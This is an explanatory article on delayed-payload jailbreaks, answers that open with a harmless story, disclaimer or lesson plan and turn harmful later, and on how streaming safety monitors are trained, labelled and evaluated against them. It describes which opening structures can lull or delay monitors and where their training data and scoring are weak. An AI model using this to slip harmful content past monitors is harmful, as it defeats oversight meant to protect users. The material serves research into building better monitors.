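# Delayed-payload attacks: jailbreaks whose answers open harmlessly and turn harmful later

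## What is a delayed-payload attack, and what does a streaming monitor see of it?

A delayed-payload attack is a technique for making a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce harmful text late in an answer that starts out harmless. The answer may open with a story, a warning or a page of background (the *benign opening*, or preamble), then give the dangerous specifics several paragraphs later (the *payload*). The order matters because many AI products check an answer while the model is still writing it, and the check can find nothing harmful until the payload begins.

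A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. From the request and the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it and starts again. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, give the step as a formula, which in the notation used below reads

$$r_t \sim p_\phi(\cdot \mid x, r_{<t}), \qquad t = 1, \dots, T.$$

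Here $x$ is the request, $r_t$ the token at position $t$, $r_{<t}$ the answer's earlier tokens, $\phi$ the model's parameters and $T$ the length of the answer. The answer up to and including token $t$ is a *prefix*, so an answer of 600 tokens has 600 prefixes. The procedure can produce an answer whose first paragraph is harmless and whose last is harmful.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding wordings, called *jailbreaks*, that get around this training. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) applies that label only to requests and classifies answers by the harm they contain. A delayed-payload attack uses a jailbreak in the request to produce harm in the answer, and a filter on answers has to catch that harm whether or not a filter on requests recognised the jailbreak.

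### Checking unfinished answers

A long answer takes time to write, so chat products usually display the tokens as they arrive, a practice called streaming. *Full-response classifiers*, however, judge an answer only once it is complete. As *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes, a company can either hold the answer back until the classifier has finished and lose the speed of streaming, or display unchecked tokens and risk users reading harmful text before the classifier has finished.

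A *streaming monitor* scores the answer while the model is writing it and can stop it midway. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, built one with freely available weights. At every position it gives the probability that the answer so far is unsafe, given the request:

$$p_t = p_\theta(\text{unsafe} \mid x, r_{\le t}), \qquad t = 1, \dots, T.$$

The monitor is a small language model with 0.8 billion parameters. At each token it produces an internal vector of 1,024 numbers, which a single linear layer turns into probabilities of safe and unsafe. The vector at position $t$ depends only on the request and the tokens up to $t$, so one pass along the answer yields a score for every prefix. The monitor doesn't score the request but uses it as context, because an opening that promises a recipe can be harmless or alarming depending on what the user asked for.

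To decide from these probabilities when to stop an answer, the monitor needs a *decision rule*. The rule picks the stopping point $t^*$, the earliest position at which the scores so far meet some condition. The simplest condition is one score above a threshold; Lenin and colleagues also accept two fairly high scores in a row. Once the condition is met, the verdict stands even if later scores fall. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) splits the monitor's output into a judgement (safe or unsafe) and an action (continue or block). This separation makes sense because a company may prefer to replace the rest of the answer, or to let it finish and send it to a human reviewer.

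Yu and colleagues describe any guard by its schedule, the list of positions at which it runs. A token-level streaming monitor has the schedule $(1, 2, \dots, T)$, and a full-response classifier has the schedule $(T)$. Their own system falls between the two, running at the end of each sentence.

Monitors also differ in what they take as input. HaloGuard 2.0 is a separate guard model that processes the text from scratch. A *probe* is a much smaller classifier that takes the internal activations of the model writing the answer, which are numbers that model already computes. Ant Group's Sing Team (*SingProbe Technical Report*, 2026) feeds a probe activations from three layers of the writing model and reports that it adds less than 0.5% overhead to serving. The probe in *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) picks a different handful of layers for each token and has about 16 million trainable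 parameters, while the models it is attached to have seven or eight billion parameters.

Despite this saving, a probe is less portable than a text-based guard. Kavumba and colleagues point out that a probe needs access to the activations and fits one particular model, whereas a text-based guard can work with any model, including one that a company rents. The gap in accuracy may be small. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a linear probe on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 that came close to separate fine-tuned classifiers in resisting attacks when every system was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The paper suggests using the probe as a first stage that takes little compute, with a stronger classifier behind it.

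### The onset

Most public safety datasets give each answer a single label, safe or unsafe, which is enough to train a full-response classifier. But a streaming monitor has to judge every prefix correctly, and when the payload comes late, the single label is wrong for most of them. If the payload of a 600-token answer begins at token 401, copying the label "unsafe" to every position mislabels the first 400 prefixes, and a monitor trained on those labels learns to treat harmless introductions as dangerous. Kavumba and colleagues note that this labeling would mark even opening words such as "I" and "The" as unsafe whenever they start an unsafe answer.

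The missing piece of information is the *onset*, which Lenin and colleagues define as the first character of the earliest passage that makes the answer unsafe. If $o$ is the token at which the onset falls, one label for the whole answer becomes a label $y_t$ for each prefix:

$$y_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the answer is safe, or } t < o, \\ 1 & \text{if the answer is unsafe and } t \ge o. \end{cases}$$

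In the example above, the first 400 prefixes now count as safe and the last 200 as unsafe. An answer that goes straight to the harmful procedure has its onset at zero, so all its prefixes are unsafe. The labels stay at 1 after the onset even if the answer ends with a harmless paragraph, because every later prefix still contains the harmful passage.

Finding the onset in a real answer is harder than defining it formally. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) built FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 request–answer pairs. They had a language model label each sentence, then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful words. By their count, only 46% of the sentences in harmful answers to harmful requests are harmful, which is another reason not to apply the whole answer's label to every part. The Sing Team checked the word labels by hand and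 found them quite noisy. They also raise a more basic objection, that harm often arises from a combination of words, so a single token has no stable label.

Their alternative is to label prefixes. They split the answer into sentences and show a judge model the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, until the judge calls the text unsafe. The onset is the start of the last sentence added. This method identifies the sentence where the answer turns harmful but not the exact word, and such a sentence often begins with neutral words. Kavumba and colleagues, who use similar sentence-level marks, therefore count an alarm as timely if it comes by the end of the marked sentence. Where two judges disagreed about an answer in the first part of their training data, Lenin and colleagues recorded no onset and left the answer out of training.

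### What the opening is made of

Benign openings vary in subject between attacks, but they fall into a few structural kinds, three of which comment on the request. In a *restatement*, the answer repeats the question before dealing with it. In a *disclaimer*, it warns, condemns or cites the law, then carries on regardless. Li and colleagues give the example of an answer that condemns poaching for its effect on local communities, then says "However" and gives instructions. In a *refusal followed by compliance*, the answer declines and then complies. Lenin and colleagues label such an answer unsafe from the point where the procedure starts, because the label depends on content and a refusal does not cancel what follows. However, *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that refusal wording at the start of a harmful answer could change a guard's verdict to harmless.

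Other openings are conventional for the genre of the answer. An *overview* gives history or general principles before the specifics. A *story or role* sets up characters and a scene, and the payload appears within the fiction. A *lesson plan* starts with aims and an outline, and *code scaffolding* starts with the routine parts of a program, before the harmful part. The Sing Team add a variant in which the user asks several questions at once and the model answers the harmless ones first. Disclaimers and refusals are often followed by a visible transition, like the "However" in the poaching answer. A lesson plan or program may have none, since ordinary ones also move from general to specific without marking the change.

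An answer can turn harmful partway through even without an attacker. In a hypothetical example from Lenin and colleagues, a user asks a harmless question about the toxicity of pesticides, and several paragraphs into its answer the model begins describing how to synthesise a poison. A filter on requests would not prevent this, because the request is harmless. Nor would it help when a model works with web pages or documents that the user didn't write, any of which may contain a planted instruction.

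It is hard to say how common such cases are. FineHarm contains 160 harmful answers to harmless requests and 12,677 to harmful ones, so the first group makes up about 1.2% of the harmful answers. This share is a poor guide to ordinary use, because Li and colleagues enlarged the harmful part of the collection with a model stripped of its safety training and with requests meant to provoke it. The counts don't show how many of the 160 answers turned harmful late, but they do show that there is little data for studying the pesticide case.

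### Stopping too early and stopping too late

Any classifier can flag safe content or miss harmful content. Lenin and colleagues point out that streaming adds two timing errors. A monitor can stop an answer that would have stayed safe, or stop a harmful one only after the user has seen the harmful text.

A streaming monitor can stop a harmless answer prematurely because the text so far is ambiguous. Half a sentence about what is needed to synthesise a compound may continue into a refusal, a textbook summary or a working procedure. Wang and colleagues describe a monitor that blocks an answer at the word "overdose" when the answer is about preventing overdoses. A full-response classifier would have had the rest of the sentence. Long answers make a false alarm more likely, because a monitor that runs at every token has several hundred chances to raise one. A single false alarm is enough to stop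 the answer if the monitor never reverses a verdict.

A guard built for complete answers can raise many false alarms on unfinished ones. Yu and colleagues tested one such guard, WildGuard, on their own set of answers that include the model's reasoning. On whole answers, its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful answers caught, was 95.4 out of 100. When it checked the growing text after each sentence, it raised an alarm at some point in 45% of the safe answers. Qwen3Guard-Stream, which the Qwen Team trained for unfinished text, did so in 13%.

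When a monitor stops a response late, the harmful tokens that reach the user between the onset and the moment the monitor fires are called *leakage*. Without a buffer between the model and the screen, some leakage is almost unavoidable, because a monitor that waits for harmful text can fire only after the model has written some. Companies can hold back a short stretch of output to catch these tokens before the user sees them. In Yu and colleagues' system, the model keeps writing while the guard checks each sentence, and the user sees a sentence only after it passes.

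A monitor that raises fewer false alarms tends to miss more harmful answers. Li and colleagues had their monitor stop an answer once it had flagged $k$ tokens as harmful, and varied $k$. As $k$ rose, the share of alarms that were correct rose from about 0.84 to about 0.98, while the share of harmful answers caught fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. A larger $k$ also means the user sees more of the flagged tokens before the answer stops. Li and colleagues leave the choice of $k$ to the company, but say that a filter for children should use a small $k$ and a customer-service bot can use a larger one.

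Scoring rules can hide premature stops. If a test measures only how soon the monitor fires on harmful answers, an alarm during the harmless opening counts as an excellent result, even though the monitor may have reacted to the request rather than the answer. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) therefore sets both an earliest and a latest permissible time for the alarm, and a monitor gets no credit for firing too early. The benchmark covers sequences of messages, but the same reasoning applies to tokens.

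### Late harm and spread-out harm

A late payload starts at a clear point in the answer, and the text after that point would be harmful on its own. Another kind of harm has no such starting point, because each passage is innocuous and only the combination is dangerous. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* makes this distinction for conversations. Harm is direct if a single message achieves the harmful aim by itself, while a decomposition attack achieves it only through several messages taken together.

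Spread-out harm defeats guards for a different reason, which is that each part can look ordinary on its own. *AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate computers, splits harmful tasks into ordinary-looking steps. No guard model flagged more than 5% of the tasks when given only the first step, and the best guard flagged 27% when given all the steps. The guards were classifying task descriptions, so the numbers do not carry over directly to answers, but they suggest that even the complete text is often not enough to detect spread-out harm. With a late payload, waiting at least gives the classifier the harmful passage.

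The border between the two is not sharp. Yu and colleagues observe that in long passages of reasoning the evidence of harm often builds up gradually. The Sing Team's sentence-by-sentence method would still mark an onset in such an answer, at the sentence where the judge model's verdict on everything so far changed. That sentence need not be harmful by itself, and another judge might well have placed the onset elsewhere.

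## Why do monitors learn so little about harm that comes late?

The training data for streaming monitors contains few answers that turn harmful late. Lenin and colleagues trained the first version of HaloGuard 2.0 on 478,532 English answers, 144,721 of them unsafe. Only 3,122 of the unsafe answers, or 2.2%, had any safe text before the harm, and the rest were harmful from the first token.

This shortage comes largely from how developers collect harmful answers. Lenin and colleagues took refusals and hedged answers from models with normal safety training, and harmful answers from models with less of it. Models with less safety training tend to start on the harmful content immediately, without a disclaimer or a story. Training data outside English are poorer still. The multilingual version of the guard was trained on a collection of data with 251,791 unsafe answers that didn't mark where the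 harm began, so its training treated each one as unsafe from the first token.

*Kelp* (2025), which presents a probe for checking streamed answers, includes a count that seems to contradict the 2.2% because it measures something different. The probe's developers had another model, Kimi-K2, find the first harmful word in each answer, and that word was among the first ten in only 1.25% of cases. Lenin and colleagues had a judge model quote the first unsafe passage, and they placed the onset at the start of the quote. If the judge quotes a whole opening sentence, the onset is at the first character, even if the first clearly harmful word is the fifteenth. An opening of a dozen neutral words is also much shorter than the stories and lesson plans of a delayed-payload attack. The *Kelp* count shows that harmful answers rarely start with a harmful word, but long harmless openings can still be rare.

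### Judging the request instead of the answer

A monitor learns by adjusting its scores to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how far the scores are from the labels. Lenin and colleagues compute the loss at every token of the answer. At the first token the monitor has the whole request but almost none of the answer. The score that minimises the average loss there is the probability that harm has already begun:

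$$p_1^* = P(\text{unsafe} \mid x, r_1)\cdot P(o = 1 \mid \text{unsafe}, x, r_1).$$

Here $o$ is again the onset position. The formula multiplies the chance that the answer is unsafe at all by the chance that an unsafe answer is harmful from its first token. In the first HaloGuard corpus, 97.8% of unsafe answers are harmful from the first token, so the best score is close to the chance that the answer as a whole is unsafe. Because the monitor has seen so little of the answer, it has to estimate that chance from the request.

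In those 97.8% of unsafe answers, the label also stays the same from beginning to end, so training seldom rewards a score that starts low and then rises. Lenin and colleagues tried to emphasise the turn from safe to harmful by weighting tokens within 16 positions of the onset five times as much in the loss. However, this extra weight applies only to the 3,122 answers that contain such a turn, which make up 0.7% of the corpus.

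A monitor trained this way can learn a *prompt shortcut*, which means classifying an exchange by its request instead of its answer. How well the shortcut works depends on how well requests predict harmful answers. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) estimates this by taking classifiers trained on requests and answers together and testing them on requests alone. Between 46% and 49% of the exchanges these classifiers blocked were unsafe, and they caught between 59% and 67% of all the unsafe exchanges. The request is therefore informative enough to lower a monitor's loss, but a monitor that relied on it alone would block more safe exchanges than unsafe ones. The paper acknowledges that a classifier trained only on requests might do better.

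The first HaloGuard corpus has 264,059 answers to harmful requests. Even if all 144,721 of the corpus's unsafe answers are among them, at least 119,338, or 45%, are safe, so a monitor can't fit these data from the request alone. But many of the safe answers are refusals, which are usually recognisable from their opening words. The easiest way to fit the corpus may therefore be to check whether the request is harmful and then whether the answer starts by refusing. This is an inference from the counts, but if it is right, adding refusals may not remove the shortcut. *SingProbe Technical Report* describes a broader mix, in which harmful requests come with harmful answers, refusals and safe alternatives, so that the monitor can't infer the label from the request.

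### The matched-pair test

Lenin and colleagues tested for the shortcut with *matched pairs*. Each pair has one request and two answers, one that turns harmful partway through and one that stays safe. Because the request is the same, a monitor can tell the answers apart only by reading them. The test set has 332 pairs, and none of its requests appear in the training data.

The first-phase guard correctly stopped the harmful answer and allowed the safe one in 13.9% of the pairs (about 46 pairs). It stopped both answers in 45.8% of pairs and neither in 40.4%, and it never stopped only the safe one. Overall, it stopped about 60% of the harmful answers and 46% of the safe ones.

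The best evidence for the shortcut in these numbers is that the guard gave both answers the same verdict in 86% of pairs. A monitor that judged only the request would do this in every pair. The absence of reversed pairs, in which the guard flags only the safe answer, is weak evidence, though Lenin and colleagues put more weight on it. They argue that a guard that read the answers would sometimes reverse a pair, so one that never does must be deciding on what the answers share. But a guard that read every answer perfectly would never reverse a pair either. The 46 correct pairs are slight evidence against a pure shortcut. If the guard had separated those answers by chance, it would have flagged the safe one about half the time, so its verdicts must have depended slightly on the answers' text.

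On the harmful answers, the guard's median first alarm came 40 tokens before the harmful text began. Either the request itself or words in the harmless opening, such as the name of a drug or a weapon, may have triggered these early alarms.

Alarms at the start of an answer help separate these explanations, because few words have appeared by then. Lenin and colleagues found that 37.4% of the false alarms from an intermediate version of the guard on public benchmarks came within the first three tokens. At the first token, the average score was already 0.59 on the safe answers the guard later flagged and 0.24 on those it did not. One token can hardly account for a gap of that size, so most of it must come from the request. The other 62.6% came later, and sensitive vocabulary may explain many of those. Lenin and colleagues found, for instance, that the guard fired on "coke" where it meant the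 drink and on "shoot" where it meant photography.

One of Lenin and colleagues' results shows that the first-phase guard did not rely on the request alone. They tested it on 400 answers to requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. Half of the answers were safe. The guard caught 84.5% of the unsafe answers and flagged none of the safe ones, which it could hardly have done by judging only the request. On the matched pairs, however, it stopped nearly half of the safe answers. The difference would make sense if most safe HarmBench answers were refusals, while the safe answers in the matched pairs discuss the dangerous topic without giving usable instructions. The guard would then have learned to treat any answer to a harmful request as unsafe unless it begins with a refusal. Lenin and colleagues don't test this version of the shortcut.

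The diagnosis is also limited because it comes from the developers' own report and concerns one guard trained on one corpus. They made the pairs with the same pipeline that later produced the guard's corrective training data, and they warn that the set favours models trained on those data. That bias inflates the later versions' scores more than it undermines the result for the first. Gains on the pairs can also mislead. In an early attempt at a correction, accuracy on the pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, while the average F1 on six public benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues partly blame writing style, because different models had written the safe and the harmful answers in the training set for that attempt, and the guard could learn to recognise the writer.

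### The Streaming Content Monitor

The best-known claim of early harm detection comes from Li and colleagues, whose Streaming Content Monitor (SCM) reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and benign answers) above 0.95 after reading 18% of the tokens on average. The result is impressive if the monitor recognises harm as soon as it appears, but less so if the harm is nearly always at the start, or if the monitor flags answers before any harm appears.

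Li and colleagues trained and tested SCM on FineHarm, their dataset with labels for sentences and words. They began with 8,338 harmful and 29,564 benign answers from an existing dataset, WildGuard. They then generated more answers with a Llama model without safety training and used a vote among three moderation tools to decide which were harmful, bringing the harmful total to 14,064. They kept only the answers whose sentence labels agreed with the label for the whole answer, and used a tenth of the remaining data as the test set.

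Like HaloGuard 2.0, SCM combines a language model (here a version of Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5 or 7 billion parameters) with a small scorer for each token. During training there is also a second scorer, which judges the whole answer from the vector of its last token. Li and colleagues combine three losses:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{tok}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{hol}} + \beta L_{\text{logic}}, \qquad L_{\text{logic}} = -\log(1 - c_{\text{hol}} + c_{\text{hol}}\, c_{\text{tok}}).$$

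$L_{\text{tok}}$ measures errors on single tokens, $L_{\text{hol}}$ measures errors on whole answers, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set their relative weight. $L_{\text{logic}}$ pushes the score for the whole answer, $c_{\text{hol}}$, and the highest token score, $c_{\text{tok}}$, to agree. If the answer scores 0.9 and the highest token score is 0.1, this loss is about 1.66. If the highest token score is also 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.09. Li and colleagues wanted the token scores to carry some information about how the answer would continue, so they partly intended early alarms.

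In the main results, SCM stopped an answer after four harmful tokens. Its macro F1 was 95.6, 97.9 and 97.5 out of 100 for the three model sizes. It stopped about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of their tokens, and over 80% within the first 30%.

The harmful words in FineHarm are spread roughly evenly from the beginning of the answers to the end, so Li and colleagues consider a shortcut based on position unlikely. But an even spread is what one would expect if most answers were harmful almost from the start. If many of them had long harmless openings followed by a payload, the harmful words would be concentrated towards the end.

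The dataset's totals suggest the same. A harmful answer to a harmful request averages 416 words and 21 sentences, about ten of them harmful. If those ten were scattered at random, the first would be, on average, around the second sentence, or within the first 10% of the text. SCM stops at 18% on average, which is about 75 words, or around the fourth sentence, into an answer of average length. So SCM could have achieved its result by stopping fairly soon after harmful text appeared. Harmful sentences probably cluster, which would move the first one later in some answers. Still, the 18% seems to depend heavily on where the harm sits in FineHarm. This is an inference from totals, since Li and colleagues don't compare SCM's stopping points with where the harm begins.

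FineHarm also allows a rough check for the prompt shortcut. Consider a rule that ignores the answers and flags every one that responds to a harmful request. Its results follow from the dataset's counts, and they are strikingly close to those of a Qwen2.5-7B classifier that Li and colleagues trained on complete answers and then ran on unfinished ones:

| | Flag every answer to a harmful request (calculated) | Qwen2.5-7B on unfinished answers (measured) |
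|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers caught | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Alarms that were correct | 67.5% | 67.9% |
| Benign answers left alone | 62.5% | 63.2% |
| Macro F1 | 78.3 | 78.6 |

The match is what we would expect if a classifier trained on complete answers relied on the request when it had only part of an answer. It doesn't prove this, because two systems can have the same totals but disagree on individual answers, and the smaller Qwen2.5 classifiers left more benign answers unflagged (88% and 79%).

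SCM did much better than the request-only rule. The 7B version raised no alarm on 97.7% of benign answers, so it must have used the text of the answers, though it is less clear what in the text it used. The Llama model without safety training wrote about 5,700 of the harmful answers in the initial collection and none of the benign ones. Some of the requests it answered already had a benign answer in WildGuard, so FineHarm probably contains pairs of answers to the same request by different writers. Lenin and colleagues had problems with pairs like these. SCM may have learned to recognise the writer to some extent, which would also allow very early alarms, but Li and colleagues' experiments can't show whether it did.

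### SentGuard's first twenty tokens

Yu and colleagues report even earlier stops for SentGuard, their sentence-by-sentence guard. It read between 4.67% and 26.69% of the tokens of a harmful answer before its first alarm, depending on the benchmark. Yu and colleagues also give the average number of tokens saved by stopping. From the two figures one can estimate how long the answers were and how many tokens the guard read:

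| Benchmark | Share of tokens read | Tokens saved | Answer length (calculated) | Tokens read (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 26.69% | 64 | 87 | 23 |
| Safe-RLHF | 18.73% | 90 | 111 | 21 |
| StreamSafe | 9.00% | 164 | 180 | 16 |
| XSTest | 7.15% | 253 | 273 | 20 |
| WildGuardTest | 4.67% | 451 | 473 | 22 |

The estimates are approximate, because an average of percentages is not quite the same as a percentage of averages. They still show that SentGuard read about 20 tokens on every benchmark, and that the percentages differ mainly because the answers differ in length. The share is lowest on WildGuardTest, at 4.67%, because its answers are the longest.

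Yu and colleagues split answers at commas as well as at full stops, so each SentGuard "sentence" has only about ten tokens. Their headline result is that SentGuard detects 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences, which means within roughly the first 20 tokens. Most of the benign openings used in delayed-payload attacks would last longer than that.

An alarm in the first 20 tokens may also come before any clear harm, because these measurements count SentGuard's "uncertain" label as an alarm. SentGuard labels a prefix safe, uncertain or unsafe, and Yu and colleagues use "uncertain" for text that contains signs of risk but not enough evidence for a confident verdict.

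SentGuard seems to draw on something other than explicit harm when it flags answers early, perhaps the request together with the way the answer begins. On WildGuardTest, it flagged 83% of the unsafe answers after the first chunk, which is about ten tokens. Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 34% after the same chunk, and GPT-5.5 flagged 23%. If those tokens were openly harmful, the other guards should have flagged more of the answers. GPT-5.5 did flag 73% by the sixth chunk, so it could recognise much of the harm once there was more text. Differences in policy or thresholds may explain part of the gap.

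SentGuard raised an alarm on only 4.5% of the safe answers in WildGuardTest, so its early alarms don't come from flagging everything. Its training data also labeled as "safe" the harmless openings of answers that later turned harmful. A monitor can raise early alarms with few false ones if the first words of an answer usually reveal whether the model is complying or refusing. In a delayed-payload attack, those words may reveal much less, because the answer can begin like an ordinary story or lesson.

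Yu and colleagues could have measured this directly, because their dataset, StreamSafe, marks the earliest sentence with unsafe evidence in each unsafe answer. But their detection scores count sentences from the start of the answer rather than from that mark, so premature alarms improve the scores.

### Do monitors fire before the harm?

In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared where two monitors, SCM-7B and Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream, raised alarms with where the harm began. They had people mark the explicitly harmful tokens in 300 answers from public benchmarks, and they took the first marked token as the start of the harm. They recorded the position of each alarm as a fraction of the answer's length. Both monitors fired near the beginning much more often than the harm began there.

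SCM also tends to fire too soon, so early harm in the test data is not the whole explanation. If it was trained on answers in which the harm starts almost at once, it may have learned to flag answers early even when the harm comes later. Fang and colleagues' explanation is that monitors trained on token labels overfit and react to isolated keywords. Alarms triggered by the request would also come early, and their experiment doesn't separate these causes.

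The size of the effect is uncertain for several reasons. Fang and colleagues were presenting a rival monitor, and it was the one whose alarms closely followed the human marks. They also chose answers in which the harm was easy to locate, which leaves out cases where it builds up gradually. Because they marked only explicitly harmful tokens, their onset can come later than the start of the harmful passage, so an alarm that is early by their definition may be on time by that of Lenin and colleagues. They compared where alarms and onsets tend to fall across all 300 answers, which doesn't show how many tokens too early the monitors fired on a typical answer. They did not test SentGuard.

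## What is a monitor taught to say about a harmless opening?

Developers training a monitor must decide what score it should give each prefix of an answer, including a prefix that contains only a harmless opening. They can label a prefix by what it already contains or by how the whole answer turns out. The two labels agree when an answer is harmful from its first token or stays safe throughout, so the choice matters mainly for answers that turn harmful later.

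### A 400-token example

Suppose a training set contains ten answers to the same request, each 400 tokens long and all with the same 300-token introduction. Nine stay safe, and the tenth turns harmful at token 301. If the developers copy the label of the whole answer to every prefix, the harmful answer supplies 400 "unsafe" labels, 300 of which (75%) are for prefixes that contain only harmless text. With onset labels, which mark a prefix "unsafe" only once the harmful part has begun, the same answer supplies 300 "safe" labels and 100 "unsafe" ones.

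Most of the monitors below learn by reducing *cross-entropy*, a loss that compares a score $p$ between 0 and 1 with a label $y$ (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe):

$$\operatorname{CE}(y, p) = -y \ln p - (1-y)\ln(1-p).$$

During the introduction the ten answers are identical, so the monitor has to give them all the same score. With whole-answer labels, the average loss at any of these prefixes is

$$L(p) = -0.1 \ln p - 0.9 \ln(1-p), \qquad L'(p) = -\frac{0.1}{p} + \frac{0.9}{1-p},$$

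and the slope is zero at $p = 0.10$. The best score is simply the share of these answers that turn harmful. With onset labels all ten labels are 0 during the introduction, so the best score is 0.

Whole-answer labels train a monitor in *forecasting*, or estimating whether the rest of the answer will become harmful. Onset labels train it in *boundary detection*, or firing once the text so far is harmful. A monitor trained on either kind of label should not stop the answer during the harmless introduction. HaloGuard 2.0, for example, stops an answer only after one score of at least 0.975 or two consecutive scores of at least 0.70.

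The 0.10 depends on the mix of training answers, which may differ from the mix in ordinary use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the example of one harmful and one harmless answer that share an opening, where ordinary cross-entropy pushes the opening's score towards 0.5. If nearly every training answer with a given opening turned harmful, a monitor trained to forecast harm would learn to stop such answers before any harm appeared.

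### When a low score is a failure

A low score on the introduction is correct under either scheme, since 0.10 and 0 are both low. After the onset, both schemes label every prefix unsafe, so the best score is close to 1 as soon as the text is recognisably harmful. A harmless opening therefore defeats a monitor only if the score rises more slowly after the onset than it would have without the opening.

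This comparison can be made exact. Let $b$ be the opening and $h_1, h_2, \dots$ the tokens of the payload. After $k$ payload tokens, the monitor's scores with and without the opening are

$$s_k(b) = p_\theta(\text{unsafe} \mid x, b, h_{1:k}), \qquad s_k(\varnothing) = p_\theta(\text{unsafe} \mid x, h_{1:k}).$$

Let $K(b)$ and $K(\varnothing)$ be the number of payload tokens already written when the decision rule fires, with the opening $b$ and with no opening. The opening has *lulled* the monitor if $K(b)$ is larger than $K(\varnothing)$. For example, if a monitor fires 12 tokens into the bare payload but 40 tokens into the same payload after a story, the story has delayed the monitor by 28 tokens, all of which add to the leakage.

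By this definition, a monitor that needs 40 tokens in both cases is slow but not lulled. A monitor that misses the payload in both cases is weak. One that fires during the story has stopped the answer prematurely, which may have been a false alarm on an answer that happened to be harmful.

The comparison can mislead if the monitor judges the request. Such a monitor may fire on the first token of the bare payload whatever the payload contains, so $K(\varnothing) = 1$ would be little evidence that it can detect harmful text. The matched-pair test would expose this. The comparison can also mislead if the payload depends on the opening. If the payload's steps refer to materials that the opening listed, removing the opening removes part of the harm.

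### Copying the label of the whole answer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained the streaming monitor of an earlier Anthropic system with whole-answer labels. They fine-tuned a language model and added a linear layer that produces a number $z_t$, called a *logit*, at every token. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the logit into a probability. A logit of 0 corresponds to 0.5, and logits of $-4$ and $4$ to about 0.018 and 0.982. The loss for an answer with the label $y$ is

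$$L = \lambda L_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \operatorname{CE}(y, p_t).$$

The sum pulls the score of every prefix towards the label of the complete answer. $L_{\text{NTP}}$ is the usual next-token prediction loss, which Sharma and colleagues add as a regulariser with strength $\lambda$. This monitor receives only the answer, and a separate classifier screens the request. The monitor therefore can't use the prompt shortcut and must base any forecast during an opening on the opening itself.

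There are two natural ways to get $p_t$ from the logits. The monitor can use the current probability, $\sigma(z_t)$, or the highest probability so far:

$$p_t = \max_{\tau \le t} \sigma(z_\tau).$$

Sharma and colleagues found that the running maximum improved performance. It also matches how a monitor works in a product, where later harmless text can't undo the monitor's decision to stop a response.

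The running maximum changes the best score for the introduction. Suppose the monitor scores the introduction at a constant $c$ and separates the harmful answer from the safe ones perfectly from token 301 onwards. In the safe answers the maximum can't fall below $c$ again, so $c$ adds to the loss at all 400 tokens of nine answers, or 3,600 tokens. Only the 300 opening tokens of the harmful answer pull it upwards. The two forces balance when

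$$\frac{300}{c} = \frac{3600}{1-c}, \qquad c = \frac{1}{13} \approx 0.077.$$

The monitor's early scores should therefore be slightly lower than under the plain version, where the best score was 0.10. One drawback is that only the highest-scoring token so far affects the update at each prefix, so most tokens contribute little to learning.

### Finding the boundary by sampling

The Qwen Team wanted a label for each token but had labels only for whole answers. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes their two-step method for locating the first unsafe token.

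For each prefix of an unsafe answer, several language models first write continuations. A full-response classifier judges each completed answer, and the prefix passes this test if the classifier labels at least 85% of them unsafe or "controversial", a category for content on which policies reasonably differ. In pilot experiments, this threshold agreed well with human annotations.

The second step corrects a flaw in the first. Some models write harmful text so readily that most continuations of a perfectly innocent prefix may be harmful. A large judge model therefore reads the prefix alone, with the instruction not to guess what comes next. If $u_{i,j}$ is 1 when continuation $j$ of the prefix ending at token $i$ gives an unsafe or controversial answer, and $J_i$ is 1 when the judge calls that prefix unsafe, the boundary is

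$$o = \min\left\{\, i : \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} u_{i,j} \ge 0.85 \ \text{ and } \ J_i = 1 \right\}.$$

The tokens before the boundary count as safe. The boundary token and everything after it take the label of the whole answer.

In the 400-token example, if the sampling models behaved like the writers of the training answers, about one continuation in ten would turn harmful, and the introduction would fail the first test. If the sampling models complied much more readily, the introduction might pass, and keeping the label safe would then depend on the judge. Continuations alone would produce a label for future harm, and adding the judge makes it a label for harm already present.

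Because a token has to pass both tests, the boundary can't come earlier than either test alone would put it. It may well come a little after the payload's true start, since the first few words of a procedure are often neutral. The monitor would then be trained to classify those words as safe. This reduces false alarms, but the labels mark the start of the harm slightly late.

*SingProbe Technical Report* criticises the method for the amount of computation it needs. With ten continuations per prefix, the 301 prefixes up to the onset in the example would require 3,010 continuations, and a classifier would then have to judge each completed answer.

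The Qwen Team's training loss averages the cross-entropy for the level of risk over all the tokens of the answer, with equal weights. A second term, for the category of harm, applies only where the label is unsafe or controversial, so a harmless opening contributes nothing to this second term.

### Weighting tokens by their scores

*Constitutional Classifiers++* keeps whole-answer labels but changes how much each token counts. It first averages the probe's logits over the last 16 tokens to get a smoothed logit $\bar z_t$. The loss then gives each token a weight that grows exponentially with this value:

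$$L = \sum_t w_t \operatorname{CE}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}.$$

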